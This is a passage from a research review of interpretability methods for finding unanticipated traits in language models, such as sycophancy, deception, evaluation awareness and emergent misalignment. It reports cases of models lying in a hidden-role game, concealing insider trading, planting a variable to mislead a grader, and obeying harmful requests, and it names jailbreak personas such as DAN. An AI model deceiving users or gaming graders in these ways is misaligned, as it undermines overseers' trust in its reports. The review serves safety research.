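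The benchmark numbers are also weaker evidence that the method works for traits than they appear. *AxBench* tested whether a concept could be detected in a short synthetic text, and many of its concepts are topics. A direction that detects a spiteful passage may not detect that the model itself has become spiteful, just as a feature for deceit may be active when a model reads a spy novel, even if the model is not being deceptive.

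The argument depends on whether the traits that surprise developers are close to ones they would have listed in advance. Almost anyone's list would include "malicious", so emergent misalignment supports open search less clearly than its unexpectedness suggests.

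## The case for other open-ended tools: discovery without a dictionary

Some researchers accept that open-ended search matters but doubt that a dictionary is the best tool for it. A dictionary search fails if no feature matches the trait or if nobody reads the right label. Four newer tools work without a dictionary. Two use a language model to describe activations in English, a third uses one to read transcripts, and the fourth groups the changes that training produced.

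### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, rebuilds an activation from a simpler description, as a sparse autoencoder does, but the description is a passage of English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built Anthropic's version from two copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt in which the activation h takes the place of one token, and it writes an explanation z of four or five short snippets. The second, the reconstructor, reads only z and produces a vector ĥ(z). Training makes this error small on average:

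‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

The formula doesn't require z to be readable, and in some early runs the explanations turned into garbled text while reconstruction kept improving. Training therefore begins with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and writes what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. In the main stage, the verbalizer writes explanations, the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activations from them, and reinforcement learning favours the explanations that give the smallest error. A penalty keeps the wording close to the warm start's. Explained variance rose from 30–40% after the warm start to 60–80% by the end of training.

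As with a dictionary, the training objective doesn't specify any traits. But the warm start gives the tool Claude's ideas about what models think, and the researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

Their clearest success concerned an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one transcript, the explanations referred to Russian well before the user mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated responses. They already knew about the behaviour and discovered only its cause, but it is hard to think of a question or a named trait that would have led them to that cause.

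An audit of another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, came closer to revealing an unsuspected tendency. The model used a macro in a program despite instructions not to, then added a variable indicating that it hadn't used one. The NLA explanations described the variable as a way to mislead a grader, a purpose the model never mentioned in its output.

To test whether such explanations capture something that affects behaviour, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while its system prompt rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. They edited the explanations to say that even numbers were penalized, passed the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two outputs. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and steering in a random direction had less effect. However, the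 original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and did not appear on Anthropic's public service. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that the steering shows only that the internal state affects the choice. That state could be a belief about rewards or, equally, a representation of the instructions.

In the largest test, the researchers looked for a concept they had already named, the model's awareness that it was being evaluated. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if the explanation for any of 50 randomly chosen tokens mentioned a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, this happened in more than 5% of transcripts, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced suspicion. Making the prompts more realistic generally lowered the rate. Šekrst and Geld object that a representation of artificial-looking prompts would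 respond the same way, even if the model had no belief about being tested.

### How much of an explanation is invented

An explanation scores well if it helps the reconstructor rebuild the activation, whether or not it is true. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, examined the NLAs that Anthropic released for four open models. A judge model split each explanation into claims and compared them with the target model's input text. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted. In one example, the text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the explanation gave Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

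The explanations were still informative. Another model, given only an explanation, could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. The judge may also have been too strict for the purposes of this report, because it would probably count a correct claim as unsupported if the claim was about something the model represented internally but did not write.

More training does not seem to solve the problem. When Lek and colleagues trained NLAs on three open models, invented claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a roughly constant rate of false claims on the Claude models. Lek and colleagues propose a modified training method, Flow-NLA, which slows the increase but does not eliminate invented claims.

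*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) used the reconstructor of one released NLA to judge explanations. The reconstructor ranked an activation's own explanation above explanations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It ranked the original above a fluent alternative that differed in one false claim only 60.2% of the time (standard error 6.7 points, chance 50%). A person would probably do worse, because the test could compare the reconstructor's guess with the real activation and a person could not. But the test had only 35 of these comparisons, and it assumed that the NLA's own explanation was true, which is doubtful because such explanations contain so much invented detail.

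Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read explanations for their themes. In their checks, claims about themes were true more often than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. This suits the search for traits, which are recurring themes. However, a verbalizer might itself introduce a recurring theme, such as tests and graders. There was little sign of this in 50 ordinary coding transcripts. The explanations mentioned evaluation in two of them, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

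### Activation oracles

An activation oracle answers questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made one by fine-tuning a copy of the target model on about a million examples. Some asked about a system prompt that the oracle could observe only through activations. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether its sentiment was positive. The rest asked for the words just before or after the place where the activations came from. To insert an activation v, the researchers put a placeholder token in the oracle's prompt and added v to the placeholder's own vector p, after rescaling v to the same length:

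p′ = p + ‖p‖ · v/‖v‖

Whether an oracle can discover an unnamed trait depends on the question it is asked. "Is the model flattering the user?" already names the trait, just as a set of contrasting examples does. Karvonen and colleagues also tried an open question, asking the oracle only to describe what was happening in the text. They took models fine-tuned on narrow bad advice, subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on the same harmless prompts, and gave the oracle the difference. An auditing agent that read the oracle's answers could typically identify the subject of the training, such as risky financial advice, about as well as it could with an existing model-diffing tool. The agent did not usually report that anything was wrong with the model's character, although most of these models showed little misbehaviour outside the subject of their training.

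When an oracle is asked a pointed question, such as whether the model thinks the user is Russian, it can also give a plausible answer based on the wording, without using the activation. For this reason, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider unprompted explanations stronger evidence. They also found that rewording a question could shift an oracle's scores by about 10%.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) describes two further problems. Answers are often too vague to be wrong, and an oracle can appear to reveal the model's thinking when it has only recovered the surrounding text and drawn conclusions from it. New training data made answers more specific, but the paper calls the overall gain in capability marginal. An oracle can also contain information that its answers don't show. When asked about sycophancy, one oracle had an accuracy of 50%, no better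 than chance, because it tended to answer "No" to everything. Its relative preference for "Yes" over "No" still separated the cases well, with an AUC of 0.83.

Asking repeatedly also helps. On a task of naming a secret word, 46.6% of single answers were correct. When Bauer and colleagues kept only answers that at least eight of ten attempts agreed on, 94.3% were correct, but this meant discarding four-fifths of the cases. They recommend oracles for complex open questions, such as why a model abandoned a line of reasoning, but note that in many settings a researcher could learn the same thing by reading the model's written reasoning.

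### Reading transcripts instead of activations

LLM-driven feature discovery hands that reading to another language model and ignores activations altogether. It has four steps:

1. Split each transcript into the user's turns, the model's reasoning and its responses.
2. Show a language model one part at a time and ask it for 10 to 20 notable features, each a few words long.
3. Convert the features into embeddings and group those with similar meanings, keeping the three parts separate.
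4. Give a language model 100 random features from each group and ask for a name of about five words.

An exploratory trial applied this to 100,000 chat transcripts from Google's Gemini. A language model then rated how interesting each group would be to a safety researcher. The groups included reasoning about how many tokens the model could still generate, doubts about whether a scenario was real or role-play, and endless loops. Few people would put these habits on a list of character traits. But the trial did not confirm them on new prompts or compare the method with a dictionary.

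The researchers also tried to predict Gemini's reasoning and responses from the features of the user's turns. This mostly failed, and the successful predictions were obvious, such as HTTP status codes appearing after a user mentioned a programming interface.

The method can find only what the reading model considers notable. The instructions gave "Sycophantic response" and "The model is depressed" as examples, with a warning not to rely on them. If a model gave slightly worse advice to users who mentioned a rival company, each response might look ordinary, and the reading model would have nothing to list. A dictionary doesn't have this limitation, though someone would still have to notice the relevant feature.

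### Clustering what training changed

In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) search for new behaviour by comparing how a model's behaviour changed after training with what its training examples encouraged. They studied OLMo 2, an open model whose developers released its training data and intermediate versions. In this study, the model's last training stage was preference training, which uses pairs of responses to teach the model to favour one over the other.

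For a random sample of real user prompts, they took the response r₀ from before this stage and the response r₁ from after it. They ran both through the earlier version of the model and subtracted the average activations:

b = mean activation over r₁ − mean activation over r₀

For each preference pair, they did the same with its two responses:

d = mean activation over the preferred response − mean activation over the rejected one

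They then calculated the cosine similarity between every b and every d. A high value means the training pair pushed the model in the direction its behaviour moved. Finally, they clustered the table of similarities to group prompts and training pairs with similar patterns, and read the examples in each cluster. The arithmetic is the same as for a contrastive direction, but the contrast comes from two versions of the model, so no one has to name a trait.

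One cluster showed OLMo 2 learning to put titles in bold, and another showed it giving longer replies to greetings. A third contained harmful requests with detailed instructions, which the model refused before preference training and obeyed afterwards. Many of the matching training pairs wrongly ranked a harmful response above a refusal. Looking at this cluster, Xiao and Aranguri noticed that the model sometimes obeyed when a harmful request ended with a harmless instruction, such as a limit of 50 words.

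They tested this on 120 such requests, with 100 responses to each. The rate of harmful responses rose from close to zero before preference training to 7.6% after it, but stayed low when they left out the extra instruction. To find the cause, they built a direction from 150 prompts that triggered the behaviour and ranked all 378,341 training pairs by their similarity to it. Retraining the model without the top 30,000 pairs cut the rate to 2.9%, compared with 6.7% when they removed 30,000 random pairs instead.

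This is stronger evidence of discovery than the other three tools have produced. Nobody had planted the behaviour, and both new responses and retraining confirmed it. Any safety team would have tested for harmful compliance, but fewer would have thought to add a word limit to the requests. Ordinary testing might still have found the behaviour, since the prompts came from real users.

The method shows only what changed between two versions, and people still have to interpret the clusters, though the same patterns appeared in eight fresh samples. On the later OLMo 3, the method revealed a weakness to harmful role-play. The share of harmful responses to those prompts rose from 39% to 70% during preference training.

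### Comparison with sparse dictionaries

| Tool | What it requires | Compute | Can it return an unnamed trait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse dictionary | Model weights, a large body of text, a language model to write labels | Training, then a simple calculation per token | Yes, if the trait has a feature and someone examines it |
| NLA | Model weights, two fine-tuned copies, text with summaries for the warm start | 1.5 days on 16 H100 chips for the main stage on a 27-billion-parameter model; about 500 written tokens per activation | Yes, but the explanation may be invented |
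| Activation oracle | Model weights, one fine-tuned copy, questions with known answers | 10 H100-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model | Only if the question is open |
| LLM-driven feature discovery | Transcripts, a language model and an embedding model | One language-model call per part of a transcript | Yes, if it is visible in the text and looks notable |
| Clustering of behaviour changes | Weights from before training, responses from before and after, preference data | No extra model to train; 12 H100-hours to rank 378,341 pairs | Yes, if training changed it |

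Few studies compare these tools directly with dictionaries, and most of those involve planted behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues' oracle was better than the best dictionary-based method at revealing which gender a model had learned to assume for its users. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an auditing agent either an NLA or a dictionary to investigate a model with a hidden motive. The dictionary had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, while the NLA also described the motive behind them. Both tools were trained on the same kind of general text, but the NLA began as a copy of the model under investigation, so it already contained some information about what had been planted there.

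Dictionaries have advantages that such tests don't measure. A feature's value comes from a simple calculation on the activation, whereas a verbalizer or an oracle is a language model whose output can include inferences beyond what the activation contains. Dictionaries also require little enough compute to run over a whole course of training, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider NLAs impractical to run on every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. A rare trait could easily appear only in the tokens that were skipped.

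OLMo 2 would allow a fairer comparison, because its weights and training data are public and nobody planted the behaviour that Xiao and Aranguri found. They did not try a dictionary on the same two versions of the model, so their result shows that discovery is possible without one, but not that a dictionary would have missed the effect of a word limit.

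## Whether the sycophancy and deception features in Claude 3 Sonnet were unexpected

The 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet did much to raise the hope that a dictionary could reveal a model's hidden character traits. Templeton and colleagues reported features for flattery, deception, secrecy and the pursuit of power in a model that the public was already using. They wrote that such features should be expected in a model trained on varied text, because that text includes countless stories about betrayal, yes-men and killer robots. They were more interested in being able to find the features in so large a model and use them to change its output.

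### The features and their effects

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the residual stream halfway through the model. They chose the middle layer because they expected to find abstract concepts there. The text used to train the dictionaries resembled Claude's pretraining data and included no conversations in the format that users have with Claude. The example passages they published came from public text collections and also lacked such conversations. These passages show where a concept appears in ordinary writing, but give little evidence of how Claude treats its users.

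The passages that most strongly activate the sycophantic praise feature include a toast to Emperor Nero and fawning speeches to other rulers. Separate features respond to sarcastic praise and to people saying they share someone's experience. The secrecy feature responds to covert operations and anonymous donations, and another feature responds to characters who bide their time before taking revenge.

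One feature is named "treacherous turns", a phrase AI safety researchers use for an AI that cooperates only until it is strong enough to stop. But the passages that activate it most strongly are about a company that changes its behaviour after an acquisition and platforms that add advertisements once they dominate a market. An appendix describes the feature more plainly, as people exposing their true goals after a triggering event. It also lists features for the desire to seize power, political revolution and villainous plots to take over the world.

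When a user claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses", Claude normally replied that it was an old idiom. After Templeton and colleagues clamped the sycophantic praise feature to five times its maximum, Claude called the user an unmatched genius. With the secrecy feature at the same strength, it planned in its written reasoning to lie to the user. With a scam email feature at ten times its maximum, it wrote a request for $1,000,000 that it would otherwise have refused. But changing Claude's behavior by clamping a feature doesn't by itself show that Claude normally has the trait, and in the flattery example its normal reply corrected the user.

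### How Anthropic found them

Templeton and colleagues mainly searched for features with prompts about a concept they had chosen. They sometimes asked Claude to write these prompts, on topics such as "AIs pretending to be good".

"Scaling Monosemanticity" doesn't give a search history for every feature, but its comparison of seven features with contrastive directions provides part of it. The seven included the features for sycophancy and secrecy, and in most cases the researchers built the contrastive direction from the same texts that had led them to the feature. So someone almost certainly had flattery and secrecy in mind before the search began.

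| Feature | How the researchers found it | Did they have the concept in mind? |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic praise, secrecy | One or two example texts | Yes |
| Unsafe code | A classifier fitted to secure and vulnerable programs | Yes |
| Treacherous turns, biding time, desire for power | Not stated, but targeted prompts are likely | Probably |
| General harm | Ranking features by their effect on a refusal | Partly, since they were studying refusals |
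| Internal conflict | Looking at features active before an untruthful reply | No, but they knew about the untruth |
| AI assistant | Seeing it active across many prompts in chat format | No |
| Destructive AI, entrapment, ghosts | Asking Claude about itself | No |

The internal conflict feature comes closest to an open-ended discovery. Templeton and colleagues could reliably make Claude say something untrue by asking it to forget a word. Claude claimed to have forgotten it, which it cannot do. Among the features active just before the reply, they noticed one for dilemmas and inner conflict. Clamping this feature to twice its maximum activation made Claude reveal the word and explain that it couldn't forget information.

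This case, which rests on a single prompt, shows how open browsing can suggest an unexpected way to change a known behaviour. A researcher who wanted to stop the false claim might not have thought to build a direction for inner conflict. However, clamping a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer, and honesty is one of the first things a researcher with a contrastive method would try.

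The AI assistant feature is more closely related to character. When the researchers clamped it to minus two times its maximum, Claude answered "Who are you?" by claiming to be a person. But Anthropic had deliberately trained Claude to behave as an assistant, so the feature helps to explain an intended trait. The features for entrapment and ghosts were less predictable, but the researchers didn't connect them to any behaviour.

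Templeton and colleagues note that models were also well known to flatter and deceive after inadequate safety training or when users got past the safeguards. By the standards set out earlier, the study's best-known features are therefore poor evidence for unsupervised discovery.

The study gives better evidence that dictionaries are easy to read. Besides steering with the contrastive directions, the researchers read the passages that most strongly activated each one. They could not interpret any of the directions from those passages, although the same few texts used to find the directions had led them to features with recognizable meanings. More examples might have helped, but a method that returns readable results is useful for discovery, even if the researchers mostly used it here to look up concepts they had already chosen.

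### From a deception feature to a deceptive model

Claude can have a deception feature without being deceptive. A model that predicts text must continue conversations in which one character lies to another, and it will do this badly unless it tracks who is lying. An honest assistant also needs the concept of deception to warn a user about a fraudulent email.

A feature is evidence of a trait when it is active in the assistant's own replies, especially when the concept is absent from the user's message and unrelated to the topic. Something other than the trait could still explain the activity, so researchers need to know whether the feature affects behaviour at its normal activation levels. The best check for a deception feature is to turn it down while the model is lying and see whether the lying stops.

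The 2024 steering experiments mostly amplified features. Templeton and colleagues typically had to clamp features beyond any value they had observed to get interesting results. They suspect this is because they changed one feature at a time, whereas related features are normally active together. A feature that makes a model lie when clamped to five times its observed maximum could still play no part in the lies the model tells without steering.

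Researchers also need a comparison model. If a deception feature is active in 2% of a model's replies, that might reflect a habit of deceiving users or just how often users ask about fraud. Model diffing on the same prompts would help separate the two, because only the model would differ.

The 2024 study covered a single model, so it had no such comparison, and the only untruthful reply it examined closely was the one about the forgotten word. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that their work had not shown any of the features to be useful for safety, and they recommended studying when the features activate.

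Whether the features were unexpected also depends on whether their labels are accurate. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activations for each of four simple features. Strong activations fitted the labels well, but weak ones fitted less well. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* therefore argues that naming features after their strongest examples gives a false sense of security. It says that when the Golden Gate Bridge feature is active, the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge.

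A feature can also stay inactive when its concept is present, which matters to anyone monitoring a model for lies. Templeton and colleagues found this error harder to measure, particularly for abstract concepts, partly because a feature may represent something narrower than its label suggests. Their dictionaries also lacked features for some concepts that Claude had clearly learned. A deception feature could easily respond to stories about liars but not to a lie told in the first person.

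### Deception features while a model is lying

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a game adapted from *Secret Hitler*, a board game about hidden loyalties. The model reads an invented transcript of five rounds in which it secretly leads the Fascist side. In the sixth round, the other players demand to know which side it is on. The model wins if they elect it president. The rules forbid lying, but this is not enforced. Each of the 38 models tested lied at least once, though Grok 3 lied in only 2 of 10 trials. Models also lied in a version that replaced the political parties with snails and slugs.

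The researchers then looked at features of Gemma 2 in the Gemma Scope dictionaries. Features labelled "deception and betrayal", "falsehoods in political speech", "deception and manipulation" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive during most of the lies. They were also inactive on selected examples from an earlier study in which a simulated stockbroker hid its insider trading from its managers. Only a feature labelled "secrecy in interactions" was reliably active. It may have been active because the game involves many secrets, and the researchers do not report how active it was when a player told the truth.

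In a second experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues used a dictionary from the company Goodfire to steer Llama 3.3 70B as it played the snails and slugs version. They tried more than 100 hand-picked features with labels related to deception, scheming, identity and similar concepts. Turning down a single deception feature, even to the minimum, never stopped the model from lying. The same tool could stop the model from mentioning bananas, so it could suppress at least some concepts.

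There were a few exceptions. Suppressing three features together occasionally prevented a lie, but the replies became badly incoherent. Turning up a feature for linking words in formal declarations produced guilty confessions that read like public apologies. Turning up "People falling for deception or trickery" made the model lie on prompts it had otherwise answered honestly. This last result resembles the 2024 finding for secrecy. Adding a deception-related feature can produce deceit, even though removing such features doesn't prevent it.

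DeLeeuw and colleagues describe their experiments as preliminary. They ran only 2 to 30 trials per model, lost some records when a hosting service closed, and had no paid computing resources. The activation test and the steering test used different models, so nobody knows whether the features that failed to stop Llama's lies were inactive while it lied. Some of the features may be necessary for playing the game, which could be why suppressing several at once ruined the replies.

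A more basic problem is that the prompt begins with an instruction to play ruthlessly to win. DeLeeuw and colleagues accept that this rules out any claim about spontaneous deception. Bluffing is part of the game, and a model may represent a bluff differently from an attempt to mislead its own user. The test shows that searching for features by label can miss a plain falsehood, but it is less clear that the falsehood reveals a deceptive character.

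In their third experiment, they chose features without using the labels. They gave 149 prompts about insider trading to Llama and sorted the responses by whether the model made the trade, found it without making it, or refused. They then ranked features by the difference between their average activity on trades and on refusals. The two groups separated clearly in plots. But the top features had labels such as "Securities market regulation" and "Trade execution code patterns", which suggests that they reflected trading more than dishonesty. The ranking also depended on sorted responses, much as a contrastive direction does.

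Other work does find features that follow deception more closely. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) compares a model's features under truthful and deceptive instructions and picks the two in each layer whose activity differed most. On a set of true and false claims, these features separated the two conditions with little overlap. One in layer 16 was active almost only under truthful instructions, and the pattern reversed in layer 32. So a dictionary can contain features that distinguish the two conditions, even if a search for the word "deception" would not find them.

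However, such features might respond to the wording of the instruction and have little to do with lying. Ma, Liang and colleagues found this kind of problem with features that appeared to represent reasoning in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026). They selected the features by contrasting texts with and without reasoning, then inserted a few tokens associated with the features into text without reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this activated between 45% and 90% of the candidate features. The same test on deception features would insert words from the deceptive instruction into an honest exchange.

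*Beyond Liars' Bench (2026)* compares probes on the raw activations of Gemma 2 27B with probes on dictionary features, over a broader range of lies. The features did about as well or slightly worse on most datasets, but they helped some probes in a setting where signs of deception overlap with other safety-related signals. To limit computation, the comparison covered only one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. At that layer, the dictionary kept most of the information that distinguishes lies from honest answers. If the same is true of the dictionaries in the game experiments, a developer who monitored only the features labelled "deception" could miss lies that a probe trained on all the features would detect.

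## How the toxic persona latent in GPT-4o was found

The game experiments tested whether features labelled "deception" had anything to do with lying. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI instead started with visibly malicious models and used a dictionary to look for the cause.

### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues first reported emergent misalignment in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. When they then asked the model about subjects unrelated to programming, its answers included calls to enslave humans.

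Wang and colleagues showed that GPT-4o can become broadly malicious without being fine-tuned on code. They had GPT-4o write one set of obviously wrong answers and one set of subtly wrong answers in each of eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Fine-tuning on either set made GPT-4o broadly malicious, but fine-tuning on correct answers did not. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a summary for general readers, gives an example from a model trained on bad car advice. When a user asks for ten ways to make money quickly, the model's first three suggestions are to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme and counterfeit money.

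The team produced the same effect in o3-mini, a reasoning model, by rewarding it for wrong answers. A reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written example, so the team suspected that training was drawing on something the model already represented.

To measure the effect, the researchers used 44 prompts from Betley and colleagues, ranging from "hey I feel bored" to a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o graded each answer from 1 to 5 for how evil it was. The researchers replaced incoherent answers with new samples. The misalignment score is the percentage of answers graded 4 or 5.

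### From 2.1 million features to ten

The dictionary had 2.1 million features, of which 64 could be active on any token. Wang and colleagues trained it on activations from the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, before any chat training, using 136 billion tokens of ordinary pretraining text. The training data therefore included no activations from a misaligned model. They expected the representations behind emergent misalignment to have formed during pretraining.

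The search itself began with the 44 prompts. The researchers ran them through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning, averaged each feature's activity over all tokens outside the system message, and calculated the change:

Δᵢ = mean of fᵢ after fine-tuning − mean of fᵢ before fine-tuning

The researchers averaged these changes over nine misaligned models, one trained on insecure code and eight on obviously wrong advice. They took the 1,000 features with the largest average increases, about one in every 2,100, as candidates.

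A feature can become more active without affecting the model's answers, so the researchers next steered the original GPT-4o with each candidate. They used the same strength for all of them, 0.4 times the typical size of an activation in that layer, and kept the 40 features that produced the most misalignment.

Some features make the text incoherent at lower strengths than others, so comparing them all at one strength would be unfair. For each of the 40 features, the researchers tried 15 strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 and chose the highest at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. They kept the ten features that controlled misalignment most strongly within this limit.

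They also subtracted these features from the misaligned models, which reduced the misalignment. According to OpenAI, subtracting the toxic persona feature almost eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal advice. Steering strong enough to cause misalignment also made some answers incoherent or cut them short.

Each feature's number is its rank by size of increase in the first step. The toxic persona is #10, and none of the nine features that increased more reached the final list. The lowest-ranked feature on that list was #573. The size of the increase helped narrow millions of features to a thousand, but it was a poor guide to which of the thousand mattered.

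### Toxic and sarcastic characters

Feature #10 had the strongest effect on misalignment. In web text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as German airmen laughing about an attack on a crowded English market, a schemer in Harry Potter fan fiction, and a man boasting about his system for seducing women. When the researchers steered GPT-4o with this feature and offered it one wish, it asked for unlimited control over everyone's lives.

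These examples would also fit a feature for harmful content in general. The best evidence that the feature represents a character comes from jailbreaks. In some jailbreaks, the user tells the model to play someone without scruples, while in others the user disguises the request, for instance as historical research. Wang and colleagues used o3-mini to sort 15,000 jailbreak prompts by whether they described such a character. The feature's peak activity separated the character prompts from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.96, and from other jailbreaks with an AUC of 0.93. A feature for harmful requests would probably have been active on both kinds of jailbreak.

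Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm. Feature #89 is most active on long passages of sarcastically bad advice, #31 on reports of someone being sarcastic, and #55 on sarcastic remarks by fictional characters. Three others, labelled "what not to do", "understatement" and "scathing review", are more loosely related. The sarcasm features have similar but not identical directions.

Different features also caused different kinds of misbehaviour. Steering with the toxic persona made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, whereas steering with the sarcasm and satire feature, #31, caused factual errors. Models trained on obviously wrong advice had more activity in feature #55 and gave more absurd answers than those trained on subtle errors. These results suggest that the labels describe something real about how the models behave. But no single feature reproduced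 any model's overall pattern of misbehaviour, and the team describes its understanding of how the features relate to misbehaviour as limited.

### What was known and what the search added

Emergent misalignment was already known before the search began. Wang and colleagues ranked the features using prompts from Betley and colleagues and used the grader to decide which ones to keep, so the search could not have revealed that the models were malicious.

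The search also led to an explanation of why fine-tuning on bad advice changes a model's other behaviour. While learning to predict text, a model learns to imitate many kinds of people, including villains and cynics. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens those characters because they make bad advice more likely, and the model takes on the rest of their behaviour too. Wang and colleagues tested part of this account by steering the original GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature and measuring how well it predicted the training texts. Steering improved its predictions on every set of wrong advice and worsened them on almost every set of correct advice, which helps explain why training on wrong advice would strengthen the feature.

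Researchers could have guessed that a persona was involved without the dictionary. After reinforcement learning on wrong answers, o3-mini sometimes referred in its written reasoning to a "bad boy persona", to "AntiGPT" or to "DAN", short for "Do Anything Now", a well-known jailbreak character. GPT-4o doesn't write out its reasoning before it answers, so this evidence could only come from another model. The sarcasm was also visible in ordinary output, and the grader's instructions included a category for satirical or absurd answers. The dictionary's clearest contribution was to turn a plausible idea into specific directions that the team could test.

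The first search was incomplete because the researchers ranked only the features that became more active. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, from December 2025, examines the 1,000 features whose activity decreased most. The largest decrease was in a feature that responds to clear, instructional web pages and, in chats, is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's reply. Adding this "assistant persona" feature back reduced misalignment to below 1% in every misaligned model and kept incoherence below 1%. Many of the features that best restored good behaviour did little to make the original model malicious when subtracted. OpenAI therefore interprets them as protective, unlike the toxic persona, which drives the misbehaviour.

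*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) accepts that fine-tuning shifts a model towards darker characters, but argues that the model also becomes worse at telling characters apart and keeping each one consistent. Such a general loss of ability might not correspond to any one feature, in which case ranking features by their change in activity would be a poor way to find it.

### Similar features in open-weight models

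GPT-4o's weights are private, so outside researchers can't check the search directly and have instead looked for similar features in smaller models. Arditi and Chen (2025), in *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, describe research from May 2025 that they stopped after learning of OpenAI's work. They trained dictionaries of 131,072 features on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, then fine-tuned both models on bad medical advice.

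The researchers ranked features slightly differently. They averaged each model's activations just before it began its answer, subtracted the original model's average from the fine-tuned model's, and found the 200 features whose directions were most similar to the difference. Claude labeled the features and rated each one's relevance to misalignment. The researchers also measured how steering affected the model's choices on 32 two-option questions, such as whether to return a lost wallet. They then selected ten features for each model by hand.

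The results resembled OpenAI's. Llama had a feature that was most active on jailbreaks asking for an evil version of DAN, and another for psychological manipulation. Qwen had features for sarcasm, sadism and fictional villains. Removing the ten selected features from one layer significantly reduced misaligned answers but didn't eliminate them. The ranking was fairly stable. In a quick check with three fine-tuning runs per model, all ten Llama features ranked in the top 200 every time. For Qwen, nine of the ten ranked in the top 200 in at least two runs, and five did in all three.

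The text used to train a dictionary may matter. Arditi and Chen trained theirs on a mixture of pretraining text, chats and a small amount of misaligned data. When they trained a dictionary for Llama on pretraining text alone, they found substantially fewer relevant features. They have little confidence in this comparison, and OpenAI's much larger dictionary worked well with pretraining text alone.

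In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) extended the search to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. They compared each misaligned model with one fine-tuned on good answers to the same kind of question, so that changes due to the topic of the questions would largely cancel out. They read the labels of the features that had changed most, selected 126 as plausible causes, and steered with each. Twenty-five caused coherent misalignment. Steering Gemma 3 with a single feature for harmful jailbreak characters made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice.

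A feature's rank again did not predict how strongly it steered the model. A feature that could cause misalignment was also not necessarily responsible for it in the fine-tuned models. Adding Gemma 2's strongest feature, labelled "Prescriptive Gender Morality", to a well-behaved model made 35% of its answers misaligned, but subtracting it from the misaligned models did not reliably restore them. A developer would be unlikely to think of testing for that trait, but the result doesn't show that fine-tuning on bad advice gave the model that trait.

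### Searching without a test for misalignment

An auditor looking for an unknown problem has no prompts that reveal it and no grader to recognize it. Wang and colleagues repeated the ranking without the misalignment prompts. They took 100 random examples from each of the nine sets of bad training data and measured how much fine-tuning had changed each feature's activity on them. The table compares the two rankings for the final ten features.

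| Feature | Rank on misalignment prompts | Rank on training data |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | 10 | 58 |
| Sarcasm and satire | 31 | 45 |
| Sarcasm in fiction | 55 | 47 |
| Sarcastic advice | 89 | 73 |
| Understatement | 249 | 322 |
| Scathing review | 269 | 316 |
| Conflict in fiction | 274 | Outside the top 1,000 |
| "What not to do" | 340 | 795 |
| Miscellaneous fiction and narration | 401 | 573 |
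| First-person narrative | 573 | Outside the top 1,000 |

Reading the labels in order is a manageable way to find these ten features, and the most important ones come early. An auditor would reach the first feature at label 45 and the toxic persona at label 58, and would have found the three main sarcasm features as well by label 73. Finding six of the ten would take 322 labels, and finding eight would take 795. The other two would take more than a thousand.

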